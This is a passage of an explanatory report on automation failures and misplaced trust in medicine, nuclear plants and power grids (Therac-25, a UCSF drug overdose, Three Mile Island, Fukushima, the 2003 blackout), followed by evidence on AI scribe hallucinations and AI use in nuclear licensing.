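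That figure misled the staff of a hospital in Yakima, Washington, where a patient developed a striped burn on her hip in December 1985. They X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL wrote that neither a malfunction nor an operator could have caused the damage, and that there had "apparently been no other instances" of it. The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff had ruled out an overdose because of the claimed improvement. Their trust matched the evidence they had, but that evidence was wrong and they could not test it.

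Three weeks after the first Tyler accident, the same operator made the same quick correction and saw Malfunction 54 again. The patient, whom she was treating for skin cancer on his face, died within a month from radiation damage to his brain. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and she and Hager practised until they could produce the message at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type.

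A sixth overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, came from a different software error. Regulators in both countries then told hospitals to stop routine treatment with the Therac-25. AECL added safety hardware independent of the computer, replaced the cryptic messages and made the machine end treatment after any dose fault. The Canadian regulator had asked for that last change in November 1985, before four of the six accidents, but AECL had instead cut the number of permitted restarts from five to three.

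The older Therac-20's software contained the same error that caused the Tyler deaths, but the machine had independent circuits, missing from its successor, that kept the beam off when the error occurred. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew as often as three times a week when new students began using it and edited the settings in unusual ways, but the error was only a nuisance. Leveson and Turner considered "software error" almost as useless an explanation as "human error", since it suggests that the only remedies are perfect software or none. Hospitals and manufacturers can also protect patients from errors they have not found by using safeguards like the Therac-20's circuits.

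### Thirty-nine tablets instead of one

In the second well-known case, in 2013, the medical center of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gave a 16-year-old boy about 39 antibiotic tablets instead of one, although nothing had broken down. Robert Wachter, a senior physician there, investigated the error for his book *The Digital Doctor* and discussed it in an interview with UCSF (2015).

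A boy with a rare genetic disease that causes repeated infections came to the hospital for a colonoscopy. A resident, a doctor in specialist training, ordered his usual antibiotic, Septra, by body weight. The dose did not match a whole tablet, so the pharmacist asked her to change it to 160 mg, which is one tablet. She typed 160, but the ordering screen had kept the unit from the previous entry, milligrams per kilogram, as Salber explains in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*. The boy weighed about 38.5 kg, so the order now called for about 38.5 tablets.

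The software showed overdose warnings to both the resident and the pharmacist, and both dismissed them. According to KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), the hospital's own analysis listed alert fatigue among the causes, along with an overly complex ordering program and a pharmacy that was too busy and easily distracted. The pharmacist also had reason to expect no trouble, because he had just asked for 160 and the order had come back with 160 in it and a doctor's signature.

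The order then went to a $7 million packing robot, which collected the tablets, sealed them in bar-coded wrappers and sent them to the ward. A hospital pharmacist told Wachter, in a passage Nicholas Carr quotes on his blog, Rough Type, that the hospital had dropped the pharmacist's check on the robot because it was so accurate. In this case too, the robot packed exactly what the order called for.

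The nurse had worked at the hospital for 10 months and was covering a ward she did not know. Ophthalmology Business (2017) notes that she had given Septra only as a liquid or into a vein, so she knew no normal tablet dose to compare this one with. The dose still seemed large to her. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided not to. She scanned the first tablet, and the system confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, and he swallowed them all. He had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered.

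Each check could work only if an earlier step had already gone right:

| Check | What it compared | What had to be right already |
|---|---|---|
| Resident's signature | The number on the screen with the number she intended | The unit beside the number |
| Pharmacist's approval | The returned order with his request | The resident's entry |
| Packing robot | The tablets with the order | The approved order |
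| Bar-code scan | The tablet and dose with the order | The approved order |
| Nurse | The dose with her own sense of a normal one | Nothing, but she believed the scan had settled the question |

In a passage reprinted by Longreads, Wachter used the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which a system has several layers of protection and an error harms someone only when it passes through a hole in every layer. If three checks each miss one error in ten and fail independently, one error in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the second and third checks only confirm that the package matches the order, they miss every mistake in the order itself, and one in ten of those mistakes gets through. UCSF's robot and bar codes protected well against packing the wrong drug, but hardly at all against a wrong dose that a doctor had signed.

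The nurse gave the tablets, and her trust in the scan can fairly be called automation bias, since she had good evidence against it. Some readers blamed her, including a commenter on MetaFilter's *The Overdose* (2015) who had worked in pharmacies before and after computers arrived. But she was the only one who stopped to ask whether the dose was strange. The hospital's analysis described a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer. A new nurse who is short of help on an unfamiliar ward needs an easier way to act on a doubt.

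The same thing has happened with simpler software. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), a case report from the insurer of Harvard's hospitals, describes a patient moving to a rehabilitation centre. Her home medication list gave her dose of the heart drug digoxin as 0.0625, with no unit. The dose that reached the centre was ten times too high. The centre's computer did not accept milligrams, so a doctor correctly converted the wrong figure to 625 micrograms. The pharmacist overrode a warning that this exceeded the daily maximum, without calling the doctor. The nurse copied the dose into the record, and staff gave it to the patient, who died.

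PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes another case, in which a pharmacy staff member accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, on the ordering system instead of Dilantin, which prevents seizures. A nurse noticed a discrepancy, but an error still followed. The article attributes both mistakes to automation bias.

### Whether ordering software costs lives

We cannot tell from these cases whether ordering software does more harm than the handwritten prescriptions it replaced, which pharmacists sometimes misread with fatal results. Researchers have tried to find out by studying whole hospitals, and their early findings were alarming.

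Ross Koppel and colleagues (2005), in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, studied a widely used system at a US teaching hospital. They surveyed 261 junior doctors, interviewed staff and watched them work, and found 22 kinds of error that the system made easier. It spread a patient's drugs over many screens, so doctors could not see them together. Some doctors mistook the tablet sizes listed by the pharmacy for recommended doses. Doctors had to order a new dose and cancel the old one in separate steps, so patients could receive both. Many of these risks occurred weekly or more often.

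The study counted opportunities for error and did not measure how many patients were harmed. It also did not compare the software with paper, so it cannot show that errors increased overall. It was valuable because it identified errors that paper did not produce, at a time when most research measured only the errors that software removed.

In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (2005), Yong Han and colleagues counted deaths among 1,942 children who had been transferred to a Pittsburgh children's hospital for specialist care. In the 13 months before the order entry software arrived, 39 of 1,394 died (2.8%). In the five months after, 36 of 548 died (6.6%). After adjustment for other differences between the children, the odds of death were still about three times as high with the software.

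Their explanation was mainly about changes in how the hospital worked, and had little to do with wrong doses. Doctors could no longer order drugs for a critically ill child until the child had arrived and staff had registered the admission. Entering an order took a minute or two, where writing one by hand had taken seconds, and this kept doctors and nurses at computers and away from the bedside. The hospital had also moved drugs from the intensive care unit to the central pharmacy, and had switched to computer ordering in six days.

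Other hospitals did not have the same rise in deaths. Mark Del Beccaro and colleagues (2006) studied a children's intensive care unit in Seattle for 13 months before and after it installed ordering software. The death rate went from 4.2% to 3.5%, a difference that chance could explain. At a Stanford children's hospital, Christopher Longhurst and colleagues (2010) found that the adjusted death rate across the hospital fell by 20% in the 18 months after installation. Teryl Nuckols and colleagues (2014) pooled studies of ordering software and found about half as many preventable drug injuries with the software as with paper orders.

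The studies' results differ partly because they looked at different patients. Han's group studied transferred children, for whom a delay of minutes matters most, while the Stanford study covered all patients, including many children in no immediate danger. Han's group also followed patients for only five months, while staff were still learning the system, whereas the Stanford study's 18 months included time after they had learned it. Later hospitals could also prepare better than Pittsburgh, for example by building standard sets of orders in advance so that a doctor could request several urgent drugs at once.

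None of these studies of deaths assigned hospitals at random to software or paper. Each compared a hospital with its own past, so other changes in staffing or treatment could have skewed the results in either direction. Han's result rests on 75 deaths, and part of the fall in deaths at Stanford may have happened anyway. Most plausibly, the software prevents many drug errors over time, but a rushed installation can kill patients when it slows urgent care. The average effect therefore doesn't predict how dangerous the first months will be at a particular hospital.

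### Errors in AI notes, summaries and warnings

Doctors now use software, often called an AI scribe, that listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note. Other tools summarise a patient's record or answer questions about it. Stanford Medicine has introduced one called ChatEHR, according to Scientific American. Most of these tools use large language models, which can leave out information or hallucinate, meaning they add information that was not in the consultation or record.

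In *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs for Medical Text Summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), doctors checked 450 notes that a language model had written from transcripts of consultations. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.5%) contained something the transcript did not support. The doctors judged 84 of these serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The notes also omitted 1,712 relevant sentences from the transcripts, and 286 of those omissions were serious.

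The 1.5% rate works out at roughly one serious invention for every five notes. Serious omissions were more than three times as common, and they are harder to catch because a doctor can spot an invented symptom by reading the note but has to remember the conversation to notice a missing one. The notes were experimental, and the error rate varied with the researchers' instructions to the model, so the figures do not describe any particular product.

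Summaries of whole records showed similar faults. Christopher Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Encounter Summaries*, had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, summarise 100 emergency visits. Of the summaries, 33% were free of errors, 42% contained hallucinations and 47% left out clinically relevant information. Current models are much stronger and may well make fewer of these errors, but a hospital cannot assume that without testing the tool on its own records.

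Makers' claims about such tools need the same scrutiny as AECL's did. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' condition and treatment for at least four Texas hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general's investigation found that its figures were probably inaccurate, but Pieces disputed the state's account. The settlement concerned the company's marketing and did not establish that anyone had been harmed.

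AI that predicts illness can fail by giving no warning. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a model that hospitals were already using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers tested it at the University of Michigan in 2021 and found an "area under the curve" of 0.63. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than one without it, and random guessing would score 0.5. The model had missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, and nobody had noticed the problem from routine use.

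Branden Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked the 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024 against the agency's recall records. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall may mean only that the maker corrected the software, so these figures measure faults and give little information about injuries.

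### How many clinicians use AI, and why harm goes unrecorded

Clinicians have taken up AI quickly. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that over 80% of 1,692 physicians were using AI professionally early in 2026, double the share in 2023. In the West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 US clinicians, which HealthDay (2026) reported in November, 89% had used AI for work in the past year, but only 20% had any formal training in it. Among primary care doctors, 78% had used it to look up medicines, 53% to review test results or images and 50% to write notes.

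The two surveys asked different questions about training. In the AMA survey, 27% of physicians reported no AI training from any source and 92% wanted more training, according to The ASCO Post's *AMA survey finds rapid growth in physician AI adoption*. Together, the figures suggest that many clinicians learn what they know about AI informally. That may be enough for drafting a letter, but it is a poor way to learn which kinds of error a tool makes.

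Few injuries have been recorded for something so widely used, but this is weak evidence of safety because hospitals have long reported few of their device problems. Leveson and Turner cite a finding by the US government's audit office, presented to Congress in 1989, that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving devices in hospitals. A 1990 law required hospitals, as well as manufacturers, to report, but someone still has to recognise that the device was involved. The Marietta patient's cancer doctor, for example, at first attributed her radiation burn to her disease or a normal reaction to treatment.

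Recognising AI's part in an injury is even harder. For *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (2024), Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 reports that the FDA had received about AI devices. They judged that 108 might involve the AI, but another 148 contained too little information to tell. Software that only drafts notes or summarises records generally falls outside the FDA's definition of a medical device, so its errors may never appear in such reports. If a doctor signs a draft note without catching a mistake, the mistake is recorded as the doctor's.

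Hospitals are also unaware of some of the tools their staff use. TechTarget's *AI adoption in healthcare moves faster than readiness* describes a 2026 survey by the equipment maker Philips in which 72% of 202 US healthcare professionals said they turned to personal AI tools when their employer's did not meet their needs. Patients often can't complain either. Nearly half of US adults told the Pew Research Center in June 2026 that they were not sure whether AI had been used in their care.

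The records also leave out errors that AI helped prevent, because hospitals rarely file reports about errors that did not happen. About 27% of the professionals in the Philips survey said AI had helped them identify or prevent a potential medical error at least three times in the previous three months. However, the survey was small, relied on recollection, and was done by a company that sells such tools.

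## What errors have come from automation in nuclear plants and power grids?

US nuclear plants document their problems more fully than hospitals do because they must report unplanned reactor shutdowns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to most of these reports, the automation worked as intended. At the Hatch plant in April 2026, for example, the protection system shut the reactor down and the operators then kept it cool.

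In most emergencies at nuclear plants, the automatic system acts first. Licensed operators then confirm that it has worked and follow written procedures to keep the hot fuel under water. When an earthquake struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, the 24 operators in the control room for units 1 and 2 waited for the shaking to stop, checked that the reactors had shut down and then began their procedures, according to TEPCO, the plant's owner.

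Operators can't look inside a running reactor, and power grid operators can't watch equipment spread over whole states, so both rely on instruments to know what is happening. In the best-documented accidents, much of the automation worked as designed, and people made errors because they misunderstood what it was doing or did not know it had stopped.

### Three Mile Island: a lamp that showed the command

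The reactor at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania heated water under high pressure, which kept it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which held steam above water, controlled the pressure, and a relief valve on top opened if the pressure rose too far. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reconstructed what happened on 28 March 1979.

Just after 4 a.m., the pumps supplying water to the plant's steam generators stopped, and the safety system shut down the turbine within two seconds. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and the relief valve opened, as it should have. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut itself down. Five seconds later, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close. A lamp on the control panel showed that the power used to open the valve had gone off, and the operators assumed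 the valve had shut.

In the Three Mile Island accident, a valve stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes. The President's Commission on the accident found that the control room lamp showed only that a signal had gone to the valve, so the lamp looked the same whether the valve had closed or jammed open.

The plant had an automatic defence against such a leak. About two minutes into the accident, two large pumps started and poured about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor's cooling system. About two and a half minutes later, an operator, Edward Frederick, shut one pump down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

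He did this because the water level in the pressurizer was rising. The operators had been trained never to let this tank fill completely, because the pressure in a full system is harder to control and might damage it. They took the high level as proof that the reactor had plenty of water. But the pressure had dropped so far that the water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam bubbles pushed water up into the tank. The operators responded by draining off more water, though the reactor was already running short. In the first 100 minutes, the system lost about 32,000 gallons, over a third of its capacity, through the stuck valve and the drain line.

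The accident combined misplaced trust with disuse. The crew relied on a lamp for information it could not give, and they turned down an automatic system that would have saved the reactor. They did so because of another instrument's reading, not because they distrusted the pumps. Frederick told the commission that the rising water level had led him to believe the injection was "excessive", and he responded as his training had taught him.

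Other evidence pointed to the open valve. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F in the pipe below the valve as a sign that it was open. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, recalled readings of about 230°F, and the recorded data reached 285°F. But that pipe normally ran hot because a valve was leaking slightly, and Zewe thought the extra heat was left over from when the valve had opened. At 4:11 a.m., an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building. An hour into the accident, the main cooling pumps shook violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators turned them off to protect the pumps from damage, which stopped the forced flow of water through the core.

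These clues are easy to see now that investigators have picked them out, but the crew had to find them among more than 100 alarms that went off in the first few minutes. They had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms were always lit in the control room, even on ordinary days. Craig Faust, another operator, told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it was giving them no useful information.

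The control panel also misled the crew about the steam generators. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that three emergency pumps were running to supply them with water. The pump lights did not show whether the water was arriving, and he did not notice that closed valves on both supply lines were blocking it. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights for the valves, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The crew did not open the valves for eight minutes. The delay did not significantly change the outcome, but it distracted them from the leak.

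By 6:48 a.m., as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been out of the water. A backup valve had stopped the leak at 6:22, but the crew did not begin running the emergency pumps at a sustained high rate until 8:26. The containment building held in most of the radioactive material, and the commission expected the release to have a negligible effect on people's physical health. The commission estimated the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion.

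Other investigations had blamed the accident on operator error. The commission agreed that the accident would have stayed minor if the crew had left the emergency cooling on, but thought this explanation missed the fundamental causes. Thirteen months earlier, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, had written that operators in a similar event had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it sent none. Regulators and designers had concentrated on the rupture of a huge pipe, which only automatic equipment can handle in time, and had neglected small leaks, which leave people time to make matters worse. An NRC official told the commission that the agency had thought of the operator as "a force for good" whose presence could only help.

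One commissioner stressed in a separate opinion that the accident had shown the safety equipment to be effective, and the evidence supports him on this. But he also wrote that regulators had paid too little attention to the operators' ability to defeat the equipment, and automatic cooling can't protect a reactor if its operators have a reason to switch it off.

### Fukushima: valves that closed when the power failed

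At Three Mile Island, operators cut back cooling that had started automatically. At Fukushima Daiichi unit 1, automatic logic shut off a cooling system that managers believed was still running.

Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, each a set of pipes running through a tank of cool water. Steam from the reactor condenses in the pipes and flows back as water without a pump. The system starts when high pressure in the reactor triggers valves on the return pipes to open, and its tanks hold enough water for about eight hours, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix A*.

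The designers also had to plan for a break in those pipes, which would let radioactive steam escape. They fitted valves that close if instruments detect a break or if the detection circuit loses power, since a dead circuit could not detect one. Engineers call such a design fail-safe, because a failure of the equipment leaves it in the position the designers judged safest.

The earthquake on 11 March 2011 set off similar logic elsewhere in unit 1 when it cut the plant's outside power supply. Within about two minutes, the valves on the main steam pipes closed automatically. Alarms signalled that a main steam pipe had broken, but none had. Japan's regulator later attributed the alarms to the power cut, according to a log published by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. TEPCO reached the same conclusion. The closure did no harm, because the plant's emergency generators were running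 and the isolation condensers came on automatically at 14:52. The operators shut the condensers off about ten minutes later, then turned one on and off to control the pressure.

The tsunami reached the plant less than an hour after the earthquake. Flooding knocked out unit 1's generators and batteries, which cut power to nearly every gauge and lamp in the control room. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* explains that the loss of battery power also made the condensers' isolation valves close. It calls the system "fail-dangerous" in that situation, because a precaution against leaks cut off cooling when the reactor most needed it.

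Investigators disagree about how far the valves closed, which depended on how long each valve's motor had power. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimated that they closed almost completely and that the condensers did not work from then on. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reports that TEPCO thought two valves had not shut fully, because the water in one tank had dropped. TEPCO's *Evaluation of operating conditions of Isolation Condenser, Unit1* (2011) reports that this tank was 65% full when staff inspected it in October 2011, compared with a normal level of 80%. On either account, the condensers removed little of the reactor's heat after the tsunami. TEPCO also suspected that a build-up of hydrogen had played a part, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

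The plant's emergency headquarters and TEPCO's head office in Tokyo went on believing that the condensers were cooling the reactor. Battery power returned to part of the panel that evening, and lamps showed the operators that two of the valves were closed. They opened them at 18:18 but soon closed one again, and the emergency headquarters did not learn of this. The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, in its *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011), treated the mistaken belief about the condensers as a serious misjudgement and found that neither the operators nor their managers understood the system well enough.

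Even in a dark control room with no working lamps, anyone who remembered that the valves close when their circuit loses power could have suspected that the condensers had stopped. The same kind of design had caused the false pipe-break alarms an hour earlier. But fail-safe logic that acts once in a plant's lifetime is easy to forget, and none of the operators on shift had used the condensers in a real emergency before.

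Remembering it might not have saved the reactor. *Research on passive cooling system with isolation condenser*, a computer analysis by Yamamoto, Narabayashi and colleagues, found that the condensers could remove the reactor's remaining heat, but some of the valves were inside the containment vessel, where the crew could not reach or power them. The false belief that cooling was working still delayed the response, because a crew that knows its cooling has failed will hurry to find another way of getting water in. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Government Investigation Committee Releases Interim Report*, a summary by a Japanese citizens' group, describes responders who guessed at the state of the plant and always acted too late. Hydrogen from the damaged core blew the top off the unit 1 building the next day.

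Whether a valve "fails safe" depends on the danger its designers had in mind. A valve that closes when it loses power protects people if its pipe is leaking, but endangers them if that pipe is the reactor's only source of cooling.

### Hatch: an office computer that stopped a reactor

On 7 March 2008, unit 2 of the Hatch plant in Georgia, the sister of the unit that shut down in April 2026, shut down automatically from full power. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008), a *Washington Post* report, traced the shutdown to a software update that an engineer had installed on a computer in the plant's business network. The computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's control systems, and the update synchronised the data on the two. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system as well.

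Accounts differ on what happened next. According to Krebs, the safety systems mistook the missing data for a drop in the water that cools the fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) describes a real drop. The reactor lost its supply of feedwater, and the level fell to about 60 inches below the gauge's zero mark, which was still about 90 inches above the top of the fuel. Two backup systems started automatically at 35 inches below zero and restored the level. The NRC's account carries more weight because it gives measurements that the plant supplied that day. Most likely, the reset disturbed the equipment that supplies the water, and the safety systems responded correctly to a real shortage.

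One of the backup systems began to oscillate, and the operators steadied it by taking manual control, a small example of the skill that Bainbridge feared automation would erode. The unit stayed shut for 48 hours. Joe Weiss, a control-system security consultant, told Krebs that such a shutdown costs about $1 million a day in replacement electricity, and that every automatic shutdown also tests the safety systems, which might fail.

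The engineer did not know that restarting an office machine would reset a control system. A company spokeswoman said that other staff had already found the two networks communicating while looking for security weaknesses, but had not yet fixed the problem. The company has since physically removed the network connections between the affected servers.

Two years earlier, a flood of data traffic on the internal network of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama locked up the controllers for two pumps that circulate water through its unit 3 reactor, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand. A controller for the plant's water-treatment equipment, also on the network, failed at the same moment, according to OODA Loop, a security news site. Machines that share a network can fail together, even though engineers often count separate machines as separate layers of protection.

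Neither event hurt anyone, and the reactors' protection systems worked. They are still useful evidence of a kind of mistake that better training in reactor operation would not prevent, because an operator can know a reactor thoroughly without knowing every computer that can affect it.

### The 2003 blackout: alarms that failed without a sound

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio left 50 million people in North America without electricity. FirstEnergy, the utility at the centre of the failure, monitored its lines with control-room computers that collected readings from the network and raised an alarm when something important changed. *August 14th Blackout* (2004), the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes how that system failed.

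Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software stalled while handling a single event, and new data piled up behind it. After that, no alarms reached the operators' screens or the printed log. FirstEnergy had not set up an alarm for a failure of the alarm system, and *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, an analysis by the industry's reliability council, adds that the company did not regularly check the program. The rest of the computer system kept collecting correct readings. The operators could have found trouble by searching their many screens one by one, but they had no reason to.

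At 14:41, the server running the alarm software failed. The stalled software moved automatically to a backup machine, which failed 13 minutes later. Each failure automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff. By 15:08 they had restarted the main server and seen that its programs were running, and they believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. They had not told the operators about the failures and did not ask them whether the alarms were working.

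There were other signs that something was wrong. While both servers were down, a screen that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Paper charts kept scrolling, but the pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading, which looks the same as a grid in a steady state. The task force found no indication that any operator noticed.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major transmission lines shut off after touching trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. As each line shut off, its power shifted to the remaining lines.

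People elsewhere whose instruments were working telephoned FirstEnergy's operators. At 14:32, the neighbouring utility AEP called about a line that had shut off and reconnected. The FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant because his system showed no such event. Calls followed from a nuclear plant, another FirstEnergy control centre and the organisations that coordinate the regional grid. The operators took the lack of alarms as evidence that the callers were wrong.

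The operators showed automation bias by trusting the absence of alarms over several independent reports. Their mistake was understandable, because alarms were the main way they learned of any change, and a caller from another company may well be looking at a different line. But FirstEnergy staff told investigators that the alarm software had failed before, so the operators could have suspected another failure. One operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about a loss of alarms, but the task force could not tell whether he wrote it then or added it later.

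A control room operator first told the computer staff about the alarms at 15:42, after the third line had gone out of service. The two groups discussed restarting the whole system but decided against it, because a restart at a dangerous moment would have taken away the functions they still had.

The regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO, should have provided an independent check. It had one program that estimated the state of the grid every five minutes and another that predicted which failures the grid could survive. Shortly after noon, an analyst turned off the automatic five-minute run to fix a fault. After fixing it, he forgot to turn the automatic run back on and went to lunch. Colleagues discovered this at about 14:40, but another fault kept the tools from working fully until 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

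US energy secretary Spencer Abraham called the blackout "largely preventable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. Untrimmed trees, not the alarm failure, brought down the lines, and the company did not routinely calculate what would happen if another line failed. But because of the alarm failure, operators lost an hour or more in which they might have acted.

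When an alarm panel is silent, either nothing is wrong or the panel has failed, and operators can tell which only if something separate shows that the alarms are working. The crew at Three Mile Island had the opposite problem, with so many alarms lit that one more gave them little information. In both situations, operators can't rely on the alarms to tell a normal plant from a failing one.

### AI in nuclear plants in 2026

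Nuclear plants now use AI mainly for paperwork. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon (2026), a US company, announced that its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was available to the whole North American fleet after six months of trials. Staff ask NIVA questions in plain language, and it answers from industry documents, with citations. It also searches reports of past events at other plants by meaning as well as by keyword. Its users include Constellation Energy, which has 26 reactors. Software from another company, Nuclearn, helps plants sort the many defect reports that workers file and, like NIVA, does not operate equipment.

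The industry can make a good argument for such tools from the history of these accidents. At Three Mile Island, a warning about operators shutting off emergency cooling went 13 months without reaching the people who needed it. Water had also leaked at least twice before into the air lines that controlled the plant's water-treatment valves, and such a leak probably started the accident. A good search tool might have found the warning, and a good sorting tool might have marked the earlier leaks as urgent.

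The same tools could cause omission errors. If a search returns nothing relevant, an engineer may conclude that nothing relevant has happened, much as FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms to mean there was no fault. NIVA's citations let a reader check what an answer includes, but they do little to reveal documents the tool failed to find. The risk may grow with a planned feature that will guide staff through troubleshooting, which Atomic Canyon expected to start testing before the end of 2026. A person who follows a wrong suggestion from it would be making a commission error, even though the tool does not operate the controls itself.

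PROMETHEUS, a project at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, is far more ambitious. The laboratory's director, John Wagner, told Congress in January 2026 that AI systems would design, analyse, manufacture and operate a reactor "with minimal human intervention", and that the work might go up to five times faster. The trade magazine POWER reported in February that the chip maker NVIDIA had joined the project. The partners plan to check their computer models against data from two small research reactors. One, an 85-kilowatt unit called MARVEL, is due to connect to the laboratory's small grid in late 2027 or early 2028.

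An AI-run reactor is therefore still only planned, and it is not settled how much people will do. The Department of Energy's wider programme includes keeping a human in the loop, which is hard to reconcile with minimal intervention. A small reactor that shuts down simply and stays cool by itself could leave people little to do. The harder cases are those like Fukushima, where conditions went beyond what the automatic logic allowed for and people had to improvise. Researchers have tested how much automation helps reactor operators in simulated emergencies, but those experiments kept people in the control room.

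The sharpest current dispute is over licensing. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* describes a test in which a government team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, which would typically take a team of people four to six weeks.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra, who work on the safety of critical systems, object to this use of AI in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group. They argue that licensing is a process of reasoning about safety, and that it loses its purpose if companies treat it as a set of documents to produce. Engineers who write an application have to explain why each claim about a reactor holds and what evidence supports it, and in doing so they may discover that evidence is missing. If software writes the explanation, fluent text can hide the missing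 evidence.

The industry and its supporters in government reply that people still check everything. Rian Bahran, the Energy Department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, said the method could transform how companies prepare their submissions while upholding the highest standards of safety. Nicholas Buggs, an NRC technology official, said at a symposium that the agency's experts always validate what its AI tools produce. Supporters can also point out that in the Energy Department's test, the AI started from an existing safety analysis. If that analysis already contained the reasoning, the software only put it into the form regulators require.

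The investigation of Three Mile Island supports arguments both for and against producing license applications faster. The commission warned that regulations had become so voluminous that companies and regulators were equating compliance with safety. An engineer who spends six weeks reformatting an analysis has less time to work on the reactor. But the commission also found that NRC staff had raised safety questions during licensing without resolving them. Producing applications faster would not help with that, and might make it worse if the same number of reviewers had more pages to read.

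The promise that experts will check the output depends on how well they do it. Reviewing a fluent 208-page document is the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people do badly, and errors may be rare enough that checking seems pointless. The promise would be more convincing if the Energy Department had its reviewers look for errors planted in such an application and published how many they found. FedScoop's account of the test gives the time saved but not the number of errors.

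## How does trust in a machine grow, fall and recover?

People usually gain trust in a machine gradually while it works and lose much of it quickly when it fails. Trust returns after a repair, though sometimes not to its earlier level. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people ran a simulated plant or took advice from a computer, and soon learned how each decision had turned out. Doctors, pilots and plant operators often have much poorer evidence of how well their machines are working, so they may keep trusting one that is wrong.

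### What people base their trust on

Lee and See described three grounds for trusting a machine, all of which John Lee and the psychologist Neville Moray had proposed in 1992. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

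A pilot may trust altitude hold because it has kept the chosen height on hundreds of flights, because she knows how it works, or because its makers designed it for level flight. The pilot of Asiana 214 misplaced his trust because he misunderstood how the autothrottle worked. He did not know that its speed protection stopped working in HOLD mode.

Trust that rests on several grounds tends to be sturdier than trust that rests on one. An operator who understands a fault can allow for it. Lee and See cite research in which people kept relying on faulty automation because they had known about the fault beforehand. An operator who knows only that the machine has always worked has less information for judging it when it fails.

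Researchers disagree about whether trust in a machine rests first on predictability, dependability or faith. Bonnie Muir expected it to develop in that order, as it does in romantic relationships. But in the experiments Muir and Moray reported in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), faith came first. Lee and See's explanation was that a new operator has seen little of the machine's performance but may have read what it is for. Jieun Lee (2020) repeated the experiment in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, with 12 students and then with a group of engineering students, and found that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. Jieun Lee's participants also came to trust the machine more as they used it, and regained trust after a fault.

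### The pasteurisation plant

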